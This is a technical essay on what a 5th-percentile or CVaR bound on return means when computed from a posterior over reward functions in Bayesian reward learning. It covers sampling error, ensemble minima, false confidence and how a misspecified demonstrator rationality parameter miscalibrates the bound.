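# What a chosen risk quantile means when the distribution over reward functions is miscalibrated

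## How a percentile of return is computed from a distribution over reward functions

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers an objective from evidence about what people want, such as their behaviour or their comparisons between outcomes. The evidence seldom singles out one objective, so the system can keep a probability distribution over the candidates and pick a course of action whose result is acceptable under all but the worst few percent of them, commonly 5 percent. The calculation takes only a few steps, but each relies on an assumption, and the 5 percent keeps its meaning only as far as those assumptions hold.

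### Rewards, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process. An agent is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a next state with a certain probability. A reward function R gives each state a score. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The return of a policy under a reward function is the expected total of the scores, with later scores shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

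V(π, R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

The same terms apply to language models, where the policy is the model that writes an answer to a prompt and the reward function scores the finished answer.

The expectation in the formula averages over randomness in the environment, so V(π, R) is a single number for each policy and reward function. A percentile of return here is therefore taken over reward functions, not over episodes. The true reward function, R*, describes what the people concerned want, and nobody observes it.

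Many methods restrict R to a weighted sum of state features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) might record whether a car is in a collision and which lane it occupies. The return is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is how often, on average, the policy encounters each feature. A computer can therefore calculate μ(π) once and find the return under thousands of candidate reward functions by multiplying μ(π) by each candidate's w.

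### From human evidence to a distribution

In inverse reinforcement learning the evidence is a set of demonstrations D, a record of which action a demonstrator took in which state. The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, needs a model of how the demonstrator's actions depend on the reward function. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard one:

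P(D | R) = product over all (s, a) in D of exp(c·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c·Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally under R from then on, and the sum runs over all actions b available in that state. The rationality parameter c sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as c grows the demonstrator approaches perfection. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior P(R), the probabilities held before any demonstration, and gives the reward posterior:

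P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

People can also supply comparisons. A person looks at two recorded attempts at a task, i and j, and says which is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference in total reward into a probability of preferring j:

P(j preferred to i | R) = exp(c·R(j)) / ( exp(c·R(i)) + exp(c·R(j)) )

Using comparisons takes far less computation than using demonstrations. Each evaluation of the demonstration likelihood requires solving the whole decision problem for the candidate R, because Q assumes optimal play. The Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons needs only the total reward of attempts that already exist. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula in Bayesian REX, a method for Atari video games. From 66 comparisons, Bayesian REX produced 100,000 sampled reward functions in about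 five minutes on a laptop. The paper estimates that the older approach would need more than ten hours for one sample.

### The quantile and the tail average

Fix a policy π and let R vary according to the posterior. The return V(π, R) then varies too, and its distribution is what a risk criterion summarises. With α for the share of posterior probability in the bad tail, value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of that tail:

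VaR_α(π) = the largest x for which P( V(π, R) ≥ x ) ≥ 1 − α

At α = 0.05 this is the 5th-percentile bound. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return inside the tail:

CVaR_α(π) = E[ V(π, R) | V(π, R) ≤ VaR_α(π) ]

Notation varies between papers. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses 0.95 for the level written above as 0.05. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also averages the left tail, and notes that other conventions average the right tail because they measure costs, where larger values are worse.

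The second formula works only for continuous distributions. A computer almost always holds the posterior as a finite list of sampled reward functions, and for that case Brown, Niekum and Petrik use a form that Rockafellar and Uryasev proposed in 2000:

CVaR_α(π) = max over σ of { σ − (1/α) · E[ max(0, σ − V(π, R)) ] }

The expectation measures how far returns fall short of a threshold σ. The best σ is the VaR. Subtracting the average shortfall in the tail from the VaR gives the average return in the tail.

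VaR is simpler, but it ignores how bad losses get beyond the threshold. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes a portfolio's VaR as the minimum loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, and its CVaR as the expected loss in those cases. Acerbi and Tasche also object that VaR can rise when risks combine. Suppose a household robot has two chores, and each chore returns −100 under a different 4 percent of the posterior and 0 otherwise. Each chore alone has a 5th-percentile return of 0, but the two together return −100 under 8 percent of the posterior, so the pair has a 5th percentile of −100. CVaR gives −80 for each chore and −100 for the pair, so it reflects the risk even when each chore is assessed alone.

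### Forty reward functions and two routes

A delivery robot can reach a door by a short route or a long one. Under every candidate reward function, the short route earns 12 for speed and the long route earns 9. The candidates differ in g, the penalty for each square of grass the robot crosses. The short route crosses three squares of grass and the long route crosses one. Forty equally weighted draws represent the posterior. In 37 of them g is 0, and in the other three it is 3, 6 and 9.

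| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Four lowest returns | −15, −6, 3, 12 | 0, 3, 6, 9 |
| Mean of all 40 | 10.65 | 8.55 |
| 5th percentile (second-lowest) | −6 | 3 |
| CVaR at 0.05 (mean of two lowest) | −10.5 | 1.5 |

Five percent of 40 is two, so the second-lowest return is the 5th percentile under Acerbi and Tasche's sample estimator. With exactly 40 draws, any number from the second-lowest to the third-lowest return is a valid 5th percentile, and the VaR formula above, read literally, gives the third-lowest. The long route has the higher 5th percentile under both conventions.

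The short route has the higher mean return but does worse on both VaR and CVaR. Brown, Niekum and Petrik maximise λ times the mean plus (1 − λ) times the CVaR, and in this example that objective favours the short route only when λ exceeds about 0.85. The VaR ranking also depends on α. At α = 0.10, the VaR is the fourth-lowest return, which is 12 for the short route and 9 for the long one, so VaR now favours the short route. CVaR still favours the long route, because the four lowest returns average −1.5 for the short route and 4.5 for the long one. Three of the 40 sampled reward functions penalise the lawn heavily, and those penalties affect the short route's VaR when α is below 7.5 percent but not when it is above.

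Optimisation also depends on these few draws. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) improves a policy in small steps along the gradient of the blended objective. Only the reward functions at or below the threshold contribute to the CVaR part of the gradient. With 40 draws and α = 0.05, that part is the average of two gradients, and the other 38 reward functions affect the step only through the mean.

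The same pattern appeared in the Bayesian REX experiments, where Brown and colleagues evaluated policies for the Atari game Beam Rider on 200,000 reward functions sampled from the posterior. One policy took no actions and let the game run for 99,994 steps until it timed out. It had the highest mean return under the posterior, 102.5, and the lowest 5th percentile, −1557.1. Its actual game score was 0. The best of four ordinary policies had a mean of 57.6, a 5th percentile of 31.5 and a score of 2,586.7. Most sampled reward functions probably gave a small reward for each step survived, which added up to a high mean return over such a long game.

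In Breakout, a policy trained on the single most probable reward function scored 401, while the best demonstration scored 32, but the policy's 5th percentile was −370.2, by far the worst in the comparison. The paper suggests that the demonstrations never reached the upper layers of bricks, so the data didn't rule out reward functions that penalise hitting them. Adding two more ranked recordings, one from this policy and one from a policy that never released the ball, raised the 5th percentile to 289.1. A low percentile can therefore result from too little evidence about the reward function as easily as from a bad policy.

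### Brown and Niekum's algorithm

Brown and Niekum work with losses instead of returns. A policy's loss under a reward function R is the best return any policy could achieve under R minus the return this policy achieves. Higher losses are worse, so a 5 percent risk level means the 95th percentile of loss. They also fix the scale of the reward function by requiring the absolute values of its feature weights to sum to 1. Without a fixed scale, a bound on the loss would be meaningless, because multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies every loss by ten without changing which policies are optimal.

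The procedure has four steps.

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The computer starts from some weights w, proposes a small random change, solves the decision problem for the changed reward function, and computes how probable the demonstrations are under it. It accepts the change or stays put according to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. Over a long run the chain visits each region of reward functions in proportion to its posterior probability. In the grid-world experiments the chain ran for 10,000 steps. Brown and Niekum discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th after that, which leaves about 495 draws.
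2. For each draw Rᵢ, compute the policy's loss Zᵢ.
3. Sort the losses in ascending order, Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Y_N.
4. Report the loss Y_k at rank k = ⌈ N(1 − α) + z·√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½ ⌉, where z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ.

The middle term in step 4 is a safety margin. The plain estimate of the 95th percentile from 495 losses is the 471st smallest, but by chance that loss may fall below the posterior's true 95th percentile. Each independent draw has a 95 percent chance of lying below the true percentile, so the number of draws below it follows a binomial distribution. The formula uses the normal approximation to that distribution to raise the rank until the risk of falling short is about δ. At δ = 0.05, the rank rises from 471 to 478.

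Brown and Niekum's printed formula is off by one. It sums the binomial probabilities from 1 to k, but the exact expression for an upper bound, given in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026), sums them from 0 to k − 1. The error hardly matters with 495 draws. With 40 draws, the formula returns the largest loss as a 95 percent confidence bound, but the actual confidence is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent.

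The risk level α refers to the spread of the posterior over reward functions, which represents uncertainty about what people want. The confidence parameter δ refers to the random draws from that posterior. If someone reran the sampler many times on the same demonstrations, with the same prior and the same c, the reported loss would be at least the posterior's 95th percentile in about a fraction 1 − δ of the runs. This assumes the draws are nearly independent. Neighbouring steps of the chain are similar, so Brown and Niekum keep only every 20th step.

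Taking more draws shrinks the margin. With a hundred times as many, the chosen rank falls from the 96.6th percentile of the sorted losses to about the 95.2nd, and the reported number converges to the posterior's own percentile. If the demonstrator did not behave as the likelihood assumes, or if c is wrong, the number still converges, but to the wrong value, and δ does not account for that error. When Brown and Niekum checked their bounds against known true losses in simulation, how often the bounds held depended on c.

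In the Bayesian REX paper, δ stands for the quantile itself. The method sorts the sampled returns and reports the δ-quantile, with no separate allowance for sampling error. With 200,000 samples, leaving out that allowance makes little difference.

### When the sample has five members

Large neural networks have too many weights for this kind of sampling to be practical, so Bayesian REX samples only the last layer's weights and keeps the rest of the network fixed. A more common substitute, especially for language models, is a deep ensemble, which consists of several neural networks trained on the same task from different random starts. The designer treats the spread of their predictions as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the members as a finite sample from a distribution over rewards and give 3 to 10 as the typical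 number. Cautious designers often score each answer by its lowest reward across the members, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds its worst-case reward this way.

Even if the five members were independent draws from the exact posterior, with none of the errors that real members share, the lowest of their scores would usually be more optimistic than the 5th percentile it might stand in for. Each draw would have a 95 percent chance of lying above the true 5th percentile, so all five would lie above it with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

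*Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) restates the classical result that the share of a continuous distribution between two ranked observations follows a Beta distribution, whatever the shape of the original distribution. The same is true of the share below the lowest of n draws, which averages 1/(n + 1) for any continuous posterior.

| Independent draws | Chance that the minimum exceeds the true 5th percentile | Average percentile of the minimum |
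|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 25th |
| 5 | 77% | 17th |
| 10 | 60% | 9th |
| 40 | 13% | 2.4th |
| 59 | 4.8% | 1.7th |

These figures apply to a single answer's reward, or to a policy's return when the designer computes one return per member and takes the lowest. Taking the minimum for each answer and then averaging over answers is more severe, because a different member can give the lowest score each time. The result can never exceed the lowest of the members' average scores. The difference depends on how often the lowest-scoring member changes from answer to answer, so this procedure doesn't correspond to a fixed percentile.

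Fifty-nine is the smallest number of independent draws for which the chance that all of them fall below the 95th percentile is under 5 percent. The figure, well known to nuclear safety engineers, comes from Wilks' formula. Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017) give the formula in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*: the largest of n independent measurements bounds a share γ of the distribution with confidence β once 1 − γⁿ ≥ β. Setting both γ and β to 0.95 gives n = 59. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) tested the formula on 1,000 simulated samples of 59 draws. In theory, the maximum should reach the 95th percentile in about 952 of them. It did so in about 940, which is within the range that chance allows.

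A designer who insists on 95 percent confidence also usually ends up with a much harsher criterion than the 5th percentile they chose, because the minimum of 59 draws sits on average at the 1.7th percentile. Using the empirical percentile directly avoids this bias but is noisy. Blatman and colleagues warn that with fewer than about 100 observations, such estimates are very imprecise near the extremes. The second-lowest of 40 draws, as in the lawn example, lies above the true 5th percentile about 40 percent of the time.

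Some designers compute a cautious score from the mean and spread of the members' returns instead of ranking them. If the returns followed a normal distribution with known mean and standard deviation, the 5th percentile would lie 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. Five members give only a rough estimate of the spread, and Hahami and colleagues put the relative error on the variance alone at about 71 percent. Blatman and colleagues describe the standard correction for an unknown mean and standard deviation, which raises the multiplier for five observations from 1.64 to about 4.2 if the designer wants 95 percent confidence. They add that the normal assumption can err on the unsafe side when the distribution is skewed. The short route across the lawn has a skewed distribution, with 37 identical returns and a few very bad ones. Its mean minus 1.64 standard deviations is about 2, but the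 second-lowest of its 40 returns is −6.

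## What a fifth-percentile claim asserts, and the level it achieves

The long route across the lawn has a 5th-percentile return of 3, so the robot's designer might claim to be 95 percent sure that the robot will earn at least 3. The designer could mean any of three things.

The claim may express a degree of belief that, given the prior, the likelihood and the demonstrations, assigns at least 95 percent of the posterior probability to reward functions under which the route earns 3 or more. It may instead express a frequency over many problems. If true reward functions came from the prior and demonstrations came from the likelihood, bounds computed this way would hold 95 percent of the time. The most demanding meaning concerns the one household that owns the robot, whose R* is fixed. If its members repeatedly gave fresh demonstrations, 95 percent of the resulting bounds would hold for that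 R*.

The coverage of a bound is how often it holds. Average coverage is measured over reward functions drawn from the prior, and fixed-truth coverage is measured at a single R*. The nominal level is the 5 percent that the designer picks, and the achieved level is how often the true return falls below the bound.

### Degrees of belief

As a degree of belief, a fifth-percentile claim is correct whenever the arithmetic is correct. It describes the model, so a poor model makes it useless but not false. People usually also want calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

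In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid asked whether a Bayesian should expect to be calibrated. His example is a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which he announced a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Dawid assumed that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability and that he sees each day's weather before forecasting the next. If a set of days is chosen by any rule that uses only information available the day before, then with probability one the average forecast and the proportion of wet days in that set converge as it grows. The same holds for interval forecasts, so the forecaster's 75 percent intervals should contain the actual temperature 75 percent of the time.

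But "with probability one" refers to the forecaster's own distribution, so he is certain of his calibration whatever his record looks like. If 80 percent of temperatures came in above his medians, he would have to attribute it to chance, which Dawid thought was a serious problem for the theory. Oakes (1985) showed how to construct, for any such forecaster, a weather process in which events he gives a 5 percent chance happen 55 percent of the time.

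Dawid also gave conditions under which a forecaster will actually be calibrated. The forecaster's model must include the process that really generates the weather, his prior must give some weight to every version of the model, and the data must eventually single out the right version. If his forecasts are still miscalibrated, the failure discredits the model. A reward learner cannot detect such a failure, because nobody ever observes R* in the way that a forecaster observes each day's weather.

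### Why an exact posterior has the right average coverage

Suppose that nature draws R* from the prior and then draws the demonstrations D from the likelihood. Let q(D) be the α-quantile of the return under the posterior P(R | D). The probability that the true return falls below the bound is

P( V(π, R*) < q(D) ) = E_D[ P( V(π, R*) < q(D) | D ) ] = E_D[ α ] = α

The first step splits the probability according to which demonstrations occurred. In the second, the true reward function given D has exactly the distribution P(R | D), so the return under it falls below the α-quantile with probability α. If the posterior has point masses, as it does over a finite list of reward functions, this probability is at most α. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) proves a general version for Bayesian credible regions. The argument holds for any sample size and even when π depends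 on D, so picking a policy for its high bound does no harm when the posterior is exact, though it does when the posterior is only approximate.

*Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the guide to the statistical software Stan, reaches the same conclusion using ranks. If we draw a true value from the prior, simulate data from it, and draw M independent samples from the exact posterior, the true value is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. The true return therefore falls below the lowest of 19 exact draws in 5 percent of cases. Simulation-based calibration tests software that computes posteriors for faults by checking whether these ranks are uniform.

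Brown and Niekum measured the average coverage of their loss bounds in 200 random grid worlds, each with a true reward function drawn at random from the set over which their prior was uniform. In one version of the experiment, the bound on the 95th percentile of loss held in 98 percent of trials on average, and the bound on the 99th percentile held in all of them. The safety margin for sampling error raises the expected figure for the 95th percentile bound to about 96.6 percent, and 200 trials leave an uncertainty of a percentage point or so, so 98 percent is close to what the proof predicts. The model of the demonstrator was also nearly correct, because the demonstrations came from an optimal policy and the likelihood assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator. An experiment like this is good evidence that the sampler works, but it can't show that any real person's R* resembles a random draw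 from the prior.

### Holding the true reward function fixed

A small example shows how far fixed-truth coverage can differ from average coverage when every part of the model is correct. Suppose the prior for a policy's true return is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 4. The evidence is one unbiased reading x of the true return, with normal error of standard deviation 4. The posterior mean is halfway between x and 10, the posterior standard deviation is 2.83, and the 5th-percentile bound is (10 + x)/2 − 4.65. The table gives the rate at which the 5th-percentile bound exceeds the true return, for one reading and for 100.

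| True return | Achieved level, one reading | Achieved level, 100 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 14 | 0.04% | 4.0% |
| 18 | under 0.001% | 3.2% |
| Average over the prior | 5% | 5% |

The average failure rate is exactly 5 percent in both columns, but with one reading, 97.5 percent of failures happen when the true return is below 10. The prior pulls every estimate towards 10, which makes the bound too low for good policies and too high for bad ones. The bound therefore fails most often for policies that are worse than expected, which are mainly what a designer wants it to protect against.

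Under standard conditions, which include a correct model, the prior's influence fades as data accumulates, and the achieved level approaches the nominal one at every true value. This result is called the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Liu and colleagues warn against relying on it with small samples. In their simulations, ordinary Bayesian regions missed the true value more often than stated under some ways of generating the parameters. They recommend aiming for fixed-truth coverage because it is the stronger property. If a bound fails at most 5 percent of the time for every possible R*, it also fails at most 5 percent of the time on average over any prior, including one the designer got wrong.

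Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, prefers to judge a method by how often its statements hold across the varied real problems on which people use it, rather than over the textbook's imaginary repetitions of one problem. For a robot sold to thousands of households, Berger's criterion is the share of households for which the bound holds. That share matches the average coverage in the proof only if the households' true returns are distributed like the prior. Suppose the true returns average 6 instead of 10, with the same spread. The achieved level is then 17 percent after one reading per household and 6 percent after 100 readings. Berger's example is forecasting stock prices, which an analyst eventually learns and can use to count how often the forecasts held. The robot's designer can't keep such a count because the designer never learns R*.

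Many applied statisticians combine these views. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that Bayesians should also use frequency calculations rather than rely on Bayes' theorem alone. Little (2006), in *Calibrated Bayes*, presents this position as a compromise built on the work of Rubin, George Box and others. In his later essay *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, Rubin gives the working rule of using Bayesian models to create procedures, then using frequencies to evaluate them in realistic situations more general than the model's assumptions. For a return bound, this means simulating true reward functions that are unlikely under the prior and demonstrators who don't follow the likelihood, and counting how often the bound fails.

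### A formula for the achieved level

Two numbers are enough to describe what goes wrong in a normal model. Suppose the estimated return equals the true return plus an error with mean b and standard deviation σ. A positive b means that the estimate is too optimistic on average. Suppose also that the posterior's standard deviation is sσ, so that s = 1 is an accurate account of the error and s = 0.5 is half the correct spread. The designer reports the posterior's 5th percentile,

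q = estimate − 1.645 · sσ

Write the estimate as V* + b + σε, where V* is the true return and ε is a standard normal variable. The bound fails when q exceeds V*, which happens when ε > 1.645s − b/σ. With Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value,

achieved level = Φ( b/σ − 1.645s )

At a nominal level of 5 percent, this gives the following achieved levels.

| s | b = −0.5σ | b = 0 | b = 0.5σ | b = σ |
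|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 21% | 37% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 11% | 23% | 41% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 5% | 13% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 0.15% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 7% |

Ordinary mistakes can put a posterior in the top row. With a flat prior, a posterior that counts every piece of evidence four times has half the correct spread. This could happen if a person makes the same comparison four times for the same reason and the likelihood treats the answers as independent. The achieved level is then 21 percent, even if the estimate has no bias. An accurate spread with an optimistic bias of one standard deviation gives 26 percent. Moderate versions of both problems together give 37 percent.

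The formula also gives the 37 percent in the table for the earlier example, where the true return is 2 and there is one reading. The prior pulls the estimate up by 4 on average, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 2, so b/σ is 2. The posterior standard deviation is 2.83, so s is about 1.41.

Collecting more data of the same kind can raise the achieved level, because it shrinks σ but leaves b unchanged if the bias comes from a wrong assumption about the demonstrator. With s = 1 and b = 0.5σ, the level is 13 percent. Four times as much data halves σ and raises the level to 26 percent, and sixteen times as much raises it to 64 percent. The level measures only how often the bound fails. The typical error of the estimate still shrinks towards b, so the bound fails more often but never by much more than b.

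A designer who suspects overconfidence might choose a stricter α. Achieving an actual level of 5 percent requires raising the multiplier from 1.645 to (1.645 + b/σ)/s. With s = 0.5 and no bias, the multiplier is 3.29, which corresponds to a nominal level of about 0.05 percent, a hundred times stricter than the target. If b is 0.5σ instead of zero, the nominal level has to be about 1 in 110,000.

Such levels are hard to use. On average, only one draw in 2,000 from a sampled posterior falls beyond its 0.05 percent point, so the roughly 495 draws in Brown and Niekum's experiments would usually contain none, and an ensemble of five networks can't locate that point. The designer could extrapolate from a fitted normal curve, but the result would depend on the curve's shape more than three standard deviations out, where there is almost no data. The right correction also depends on s and b, which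 the designer doesn't know and which can differ between policies. If one policy has s = 0.5 and another has s = 1, a nominal level of 0.05 percent gives an achieved level of 5 percent for the first and 0.05 percent for the second, which may reverse their ranking.

Switching from VaR to CVaR doesn't help much either. For a normal distribution, the average of the worst 5 percent lies 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose the estimated return is 10 and the correct standard deviation is 4, so the correct VaR is 3.4 and the correct CVaR is 1.7. If the posterior has a standard deviation of 2 instead, the reported VaR is 6.7 and the reported CVaR is 5.9, which is at about the 15th percentile of the correct distribution. The reported CVaR is higher than even the correct VaR whenever the reported standard deviation is less than about 80 percent of the correct one.

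### The false confidence theorem

Some statisticians think the trouble with fixed truths has a more basic cause than wrong priors or small samples. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) starts with satellite operators, who track objects in orbit with some error and compute the probability that two of them will collide. Let r be the combined radius of the two objects and S the standard deviation of the error in their relative position. Suppose the best estimate of the miss distance is 5r. Past a certain point, worse tracking lowers the computed probability of collision, from about 1.5 percent when S is 3.5r to 0.12 percent when S is 20r and 0.002 percent when S is 160r.

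The reason is that a collision requires the relative position to fall inside a small disc. As the uncertainty grows, the probability spreads over a larger area, leaving less of it inside the disc. The computed probability of collision can't exceed 1 − exp(−r²/2S²), even if the best estimate is a direct hit. At S = 10r this is 0.5 percent, so the analyst will be at least 99.5 percent confident of safety even when the two objects are heading straight for each other. Balch and colleagues report that values of S/r above ten are normal in practice.

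A NASA group treats any collision probability above 0.044 percent as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold catches 91 percent of impending head-on collisions when S is 10r and 65 percent when S is 20r. When S exceeds about 34r, it catches none, because the highest probability the method can produce is below the threshold. The stricter α in the normal model has the same weakness, since a threshold that suits one quality of data is wrong for another.

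Balch and colleagues then prove that every posterior with a bounded density has this defect for some proposition. For any true value of the parameters, any α, and any frequency p below 1, some false proposition gets a posterior probability of at least 1 − α in at least a share p of datasets. The proof uses a small neighbourhood around the true value. The neighbourhood's posterior probability is at most its size times the peak height of the density, so a small enough neighbourhood has a probability below α in nearly every dataset. The proposition that the truth lies outside the neighbourhood is false, but it gets the remaining probability, which is more than 1 − α in those datasets.

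In this form the theorem is almost trivial, since nobody needs to know whether the reward weights lie outside a tiny ball around R*. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) stresses that the theorem proves only that such propositions exist, and *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) describes very large false hypotheses as the theorem's trivial cases. The theorem's practical importance depends on whether it affects a proposition that people care about.

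In the simplest example in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018), an analyst sees one number drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown limit, whose true value is 1. With a standard prior, the one-sided 95 percent bound on the limit holds in exactly 95 percent of datasets. Yet in more than 80 percent of datasets, the posterior gives a probability below 50 percent that the limit is between 0.7 and 1.3. The problem gets much worse for non-linear combinations of several unknowns. In an example where the ratio of two normal means has a true value of 10, the posterior gives the range from 6 to 14 a probability of 5 percent or less in over 80 percent of datasets, even with 100 observations of each variable.

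A 5th-percentile bound on return is one-sided, which is the favourable case. If the return is a weighted sum of features, the prior on the weights is flat and their posterior is normal, then the achieved level is exactly 5 percent at every R*, and noisier evidence lowers the bound, as it should. Brown and Niekum's loss is less favourable because it involves the best return any policy could achieve, which is a non-linear function of the weights, and because the absolute values of their weights must sum to 1.

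Under that constraint, greater ignorance can make a policy appear safer. If a policy encounters one feature exactly once and no others, its return equals that feature's weight, and the worst possible return is −1. With a uniform prior and no evidence, the 5th percentile of return is −0.28 for eight features and −0.02 for 100. Adding 92 features the designer knows nothing about moves the bound almost to zero, much as poor tracking lowers the computed probability of collision. If the true reward function puts all its weight on penalising the one feature the policy encounters, the true return is −1 and the bound of −0.02 overstates it by 0.98.

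Bayesians can reply that the theorem concerns fixed truths and doesn't affect average coverage. In Liu and colleagues' terms, fixing the truth amounts to having a true prior with all its probability at one point. Any spread-out prior is then wrong, so the proof of average coverage no longer applies. If reward functions were uniform draws over 100 features, the bound of −0.02 would fail in exactly 5 percent of cases. Similarly, if satellites' relative positions were as widely spread as the prior assumes, 99.5 percent of the pairs with a computed safety of 99.5 percent would miss each other. A Bayesian operator could still manoeuvre because of the remaining 0.5 percent, since that decision also depends on how bad a collision would be.

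The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about which average is relevant. The Bayesian reply is convincing when there is a real population of true reward functions and the prior describes it. A company with robots in a million homes has such a population, even if it knows little about how they are distributed. A designer serving one group of people has a single R*, and a uniform prior over feature weights makes computation convenient but doesn't describe how people come to want things, so nothing guarantees that the cases in which the bound fails are rare.

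Balch and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a false proposition may receive a confidence of 1 − α in at most a share α of datasets. Ordinary confidence regions meet it. In the satellite case, an operator draws an ellipsoid around each estimated position and manoeuvres whenever the two ellipsoids overlap. If the ellipsoids extend four standard deviations from the centre in each direction, and the tracking errors are normal and unbiased, the collision rate is at most 0.227 percent.

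The equivalent for rewards is to find a region of weights that contains R* in 95 percent of datasets and report the lowest return within it. The guarantee then covers every policy at once, but the bound is looser. With eight feature weights and normal errors, it lies 3.94 standard deviations below the estimate instead of 1.645. A bound for one quantity alone can be tighter. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2026) responds to Balch and colleagues with confidence distributions, which spread confidence over the possible values of a quantity using coverage instead of a prior. The paper argues that these avoid false confidence in a simplified satellite problem.

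## Errors introduced by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In the normal model, the bias b of the estimate and the ratio s of the stated spread to the correct one describe a faulty bound. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a badly chosen rationality parameter c can both bias the estimate and make the stated spread wrong.

### How c weights each action

Suppose a demonstrator takes action a in state s, and under some candidate reward function R that action is worse than the best one by a gap Δ. With |A| actions to choose from, the likelihood formula implies

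exp(−cΔ) / |A| ≤ P(a | s, R) ≤ exp(−cΔ)

Each apparent mistake cuts the posterior probability of R by a factor of roughly exp(cΔ). When Δ = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 at c = 10 and 148 at c = 50. Raising c fivefold has about the same effect as counting every apparent mistake five times.

The right c also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every Q-value by ten, which has the same effect on the likelihood as multiplying c by ten. Brown and Niekum fix the scale of the rewards, but the gaps between actions' Q-values still differ from task to task, so a c that worked on one task may be wrong for the next.

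This example shows how a wrong c changes the achieved level. A person often walks past a lawn and can save k seconds by crossing one square of grass. Each second saved is worth 1, the penalty for the grass is g, and k varies evenly over a wide range from day to day. The person's choices follow the likelihood formula with a true rationality of c₀, but the robot assumes c. With a flat prior and many observed choices, the posterior variance of g is proportional to 1/c, and the variance of the estimate's actual error is proportional to 1/c₀, with the same constant. The estimate is unbiased, so s = √(c₀/c), and the formula for the achieved level gives these results at a nominal 5 percent.

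| Assumed c | s | Achieved level |
|---|---|---|
| c₀/4 | 2 | 0.05% |
| c₀/2 | 1.41 | 1% |
| c₀ | 1 | 5% |
| 2c₀ | 0.71 | 12% |
| 5c₀ | 0.45 | 23% |
| 10c₀ | 0.32 | 30% |

If k is the same every day, a wrong c biases the estimate of g instead. For example, if the person walks round the grass on 90 percent of days, g exceeds k by ln 9/c₀, or about 2.2/c₀. A robot that assumes c = 5c₀ infers a difference of only 0.44/c₀, because a person that reliable would cross the grass one day in ten only if they minded it little more than the delay. The robot therefore underestimates the penalty, and more observations make it more confident in the wrong estimate.

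### Tests on 200 grid worlds

Brown and Niekum tested their loss bounds in grid worlds of 9×9 cells. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, and a move went in the intended direction 70 percent of the time. They obtained the 98 percent accuracy with c set to 100. This setting errs slightly towards caution because it allows for rare mistakes that the optimal demonstrator never made.

The bound on the 95th percentile of loss averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. An older bound by Syed and Schapire, which doesn't use a softmax model of the demonstrator's choices, averaged 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine. No loss in these worlds can exceed 20, because the weights sum to 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the older bound was useless with so few demonstrations. The softmax model makes the newer bound tight enough to use after a few demonstrations,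 but it can also make that bound wrong.

Brown and Niekum then had the demonstrator take a random action 20 percent of the time. For values of c above 1 and up to 10, the bound stayed highly accurate and was still tighter than a worst-case bound. At c = 50, it often understated the true loss. They attribute this to overfitting, because the method treated the random actions as deliberate. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations, so a designer who copied a conventional setting could easily have chosen a value in the range where the bound failed.

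No single c describes this demonstrator. In a state with four actions and one best choice, the demonstrator picks the best action 85 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time, however bad they are. The softmax formula reproduces those odds at c = 28 if the gap is 0.1, but at c = 5.7 if the gap is 0.5. At c = 50, the formula gives an action with a gap of 0.5 a probability of about one in 70 billion. A few such actions are enough to rule out the true reward function in favour of one under which they are less bad.

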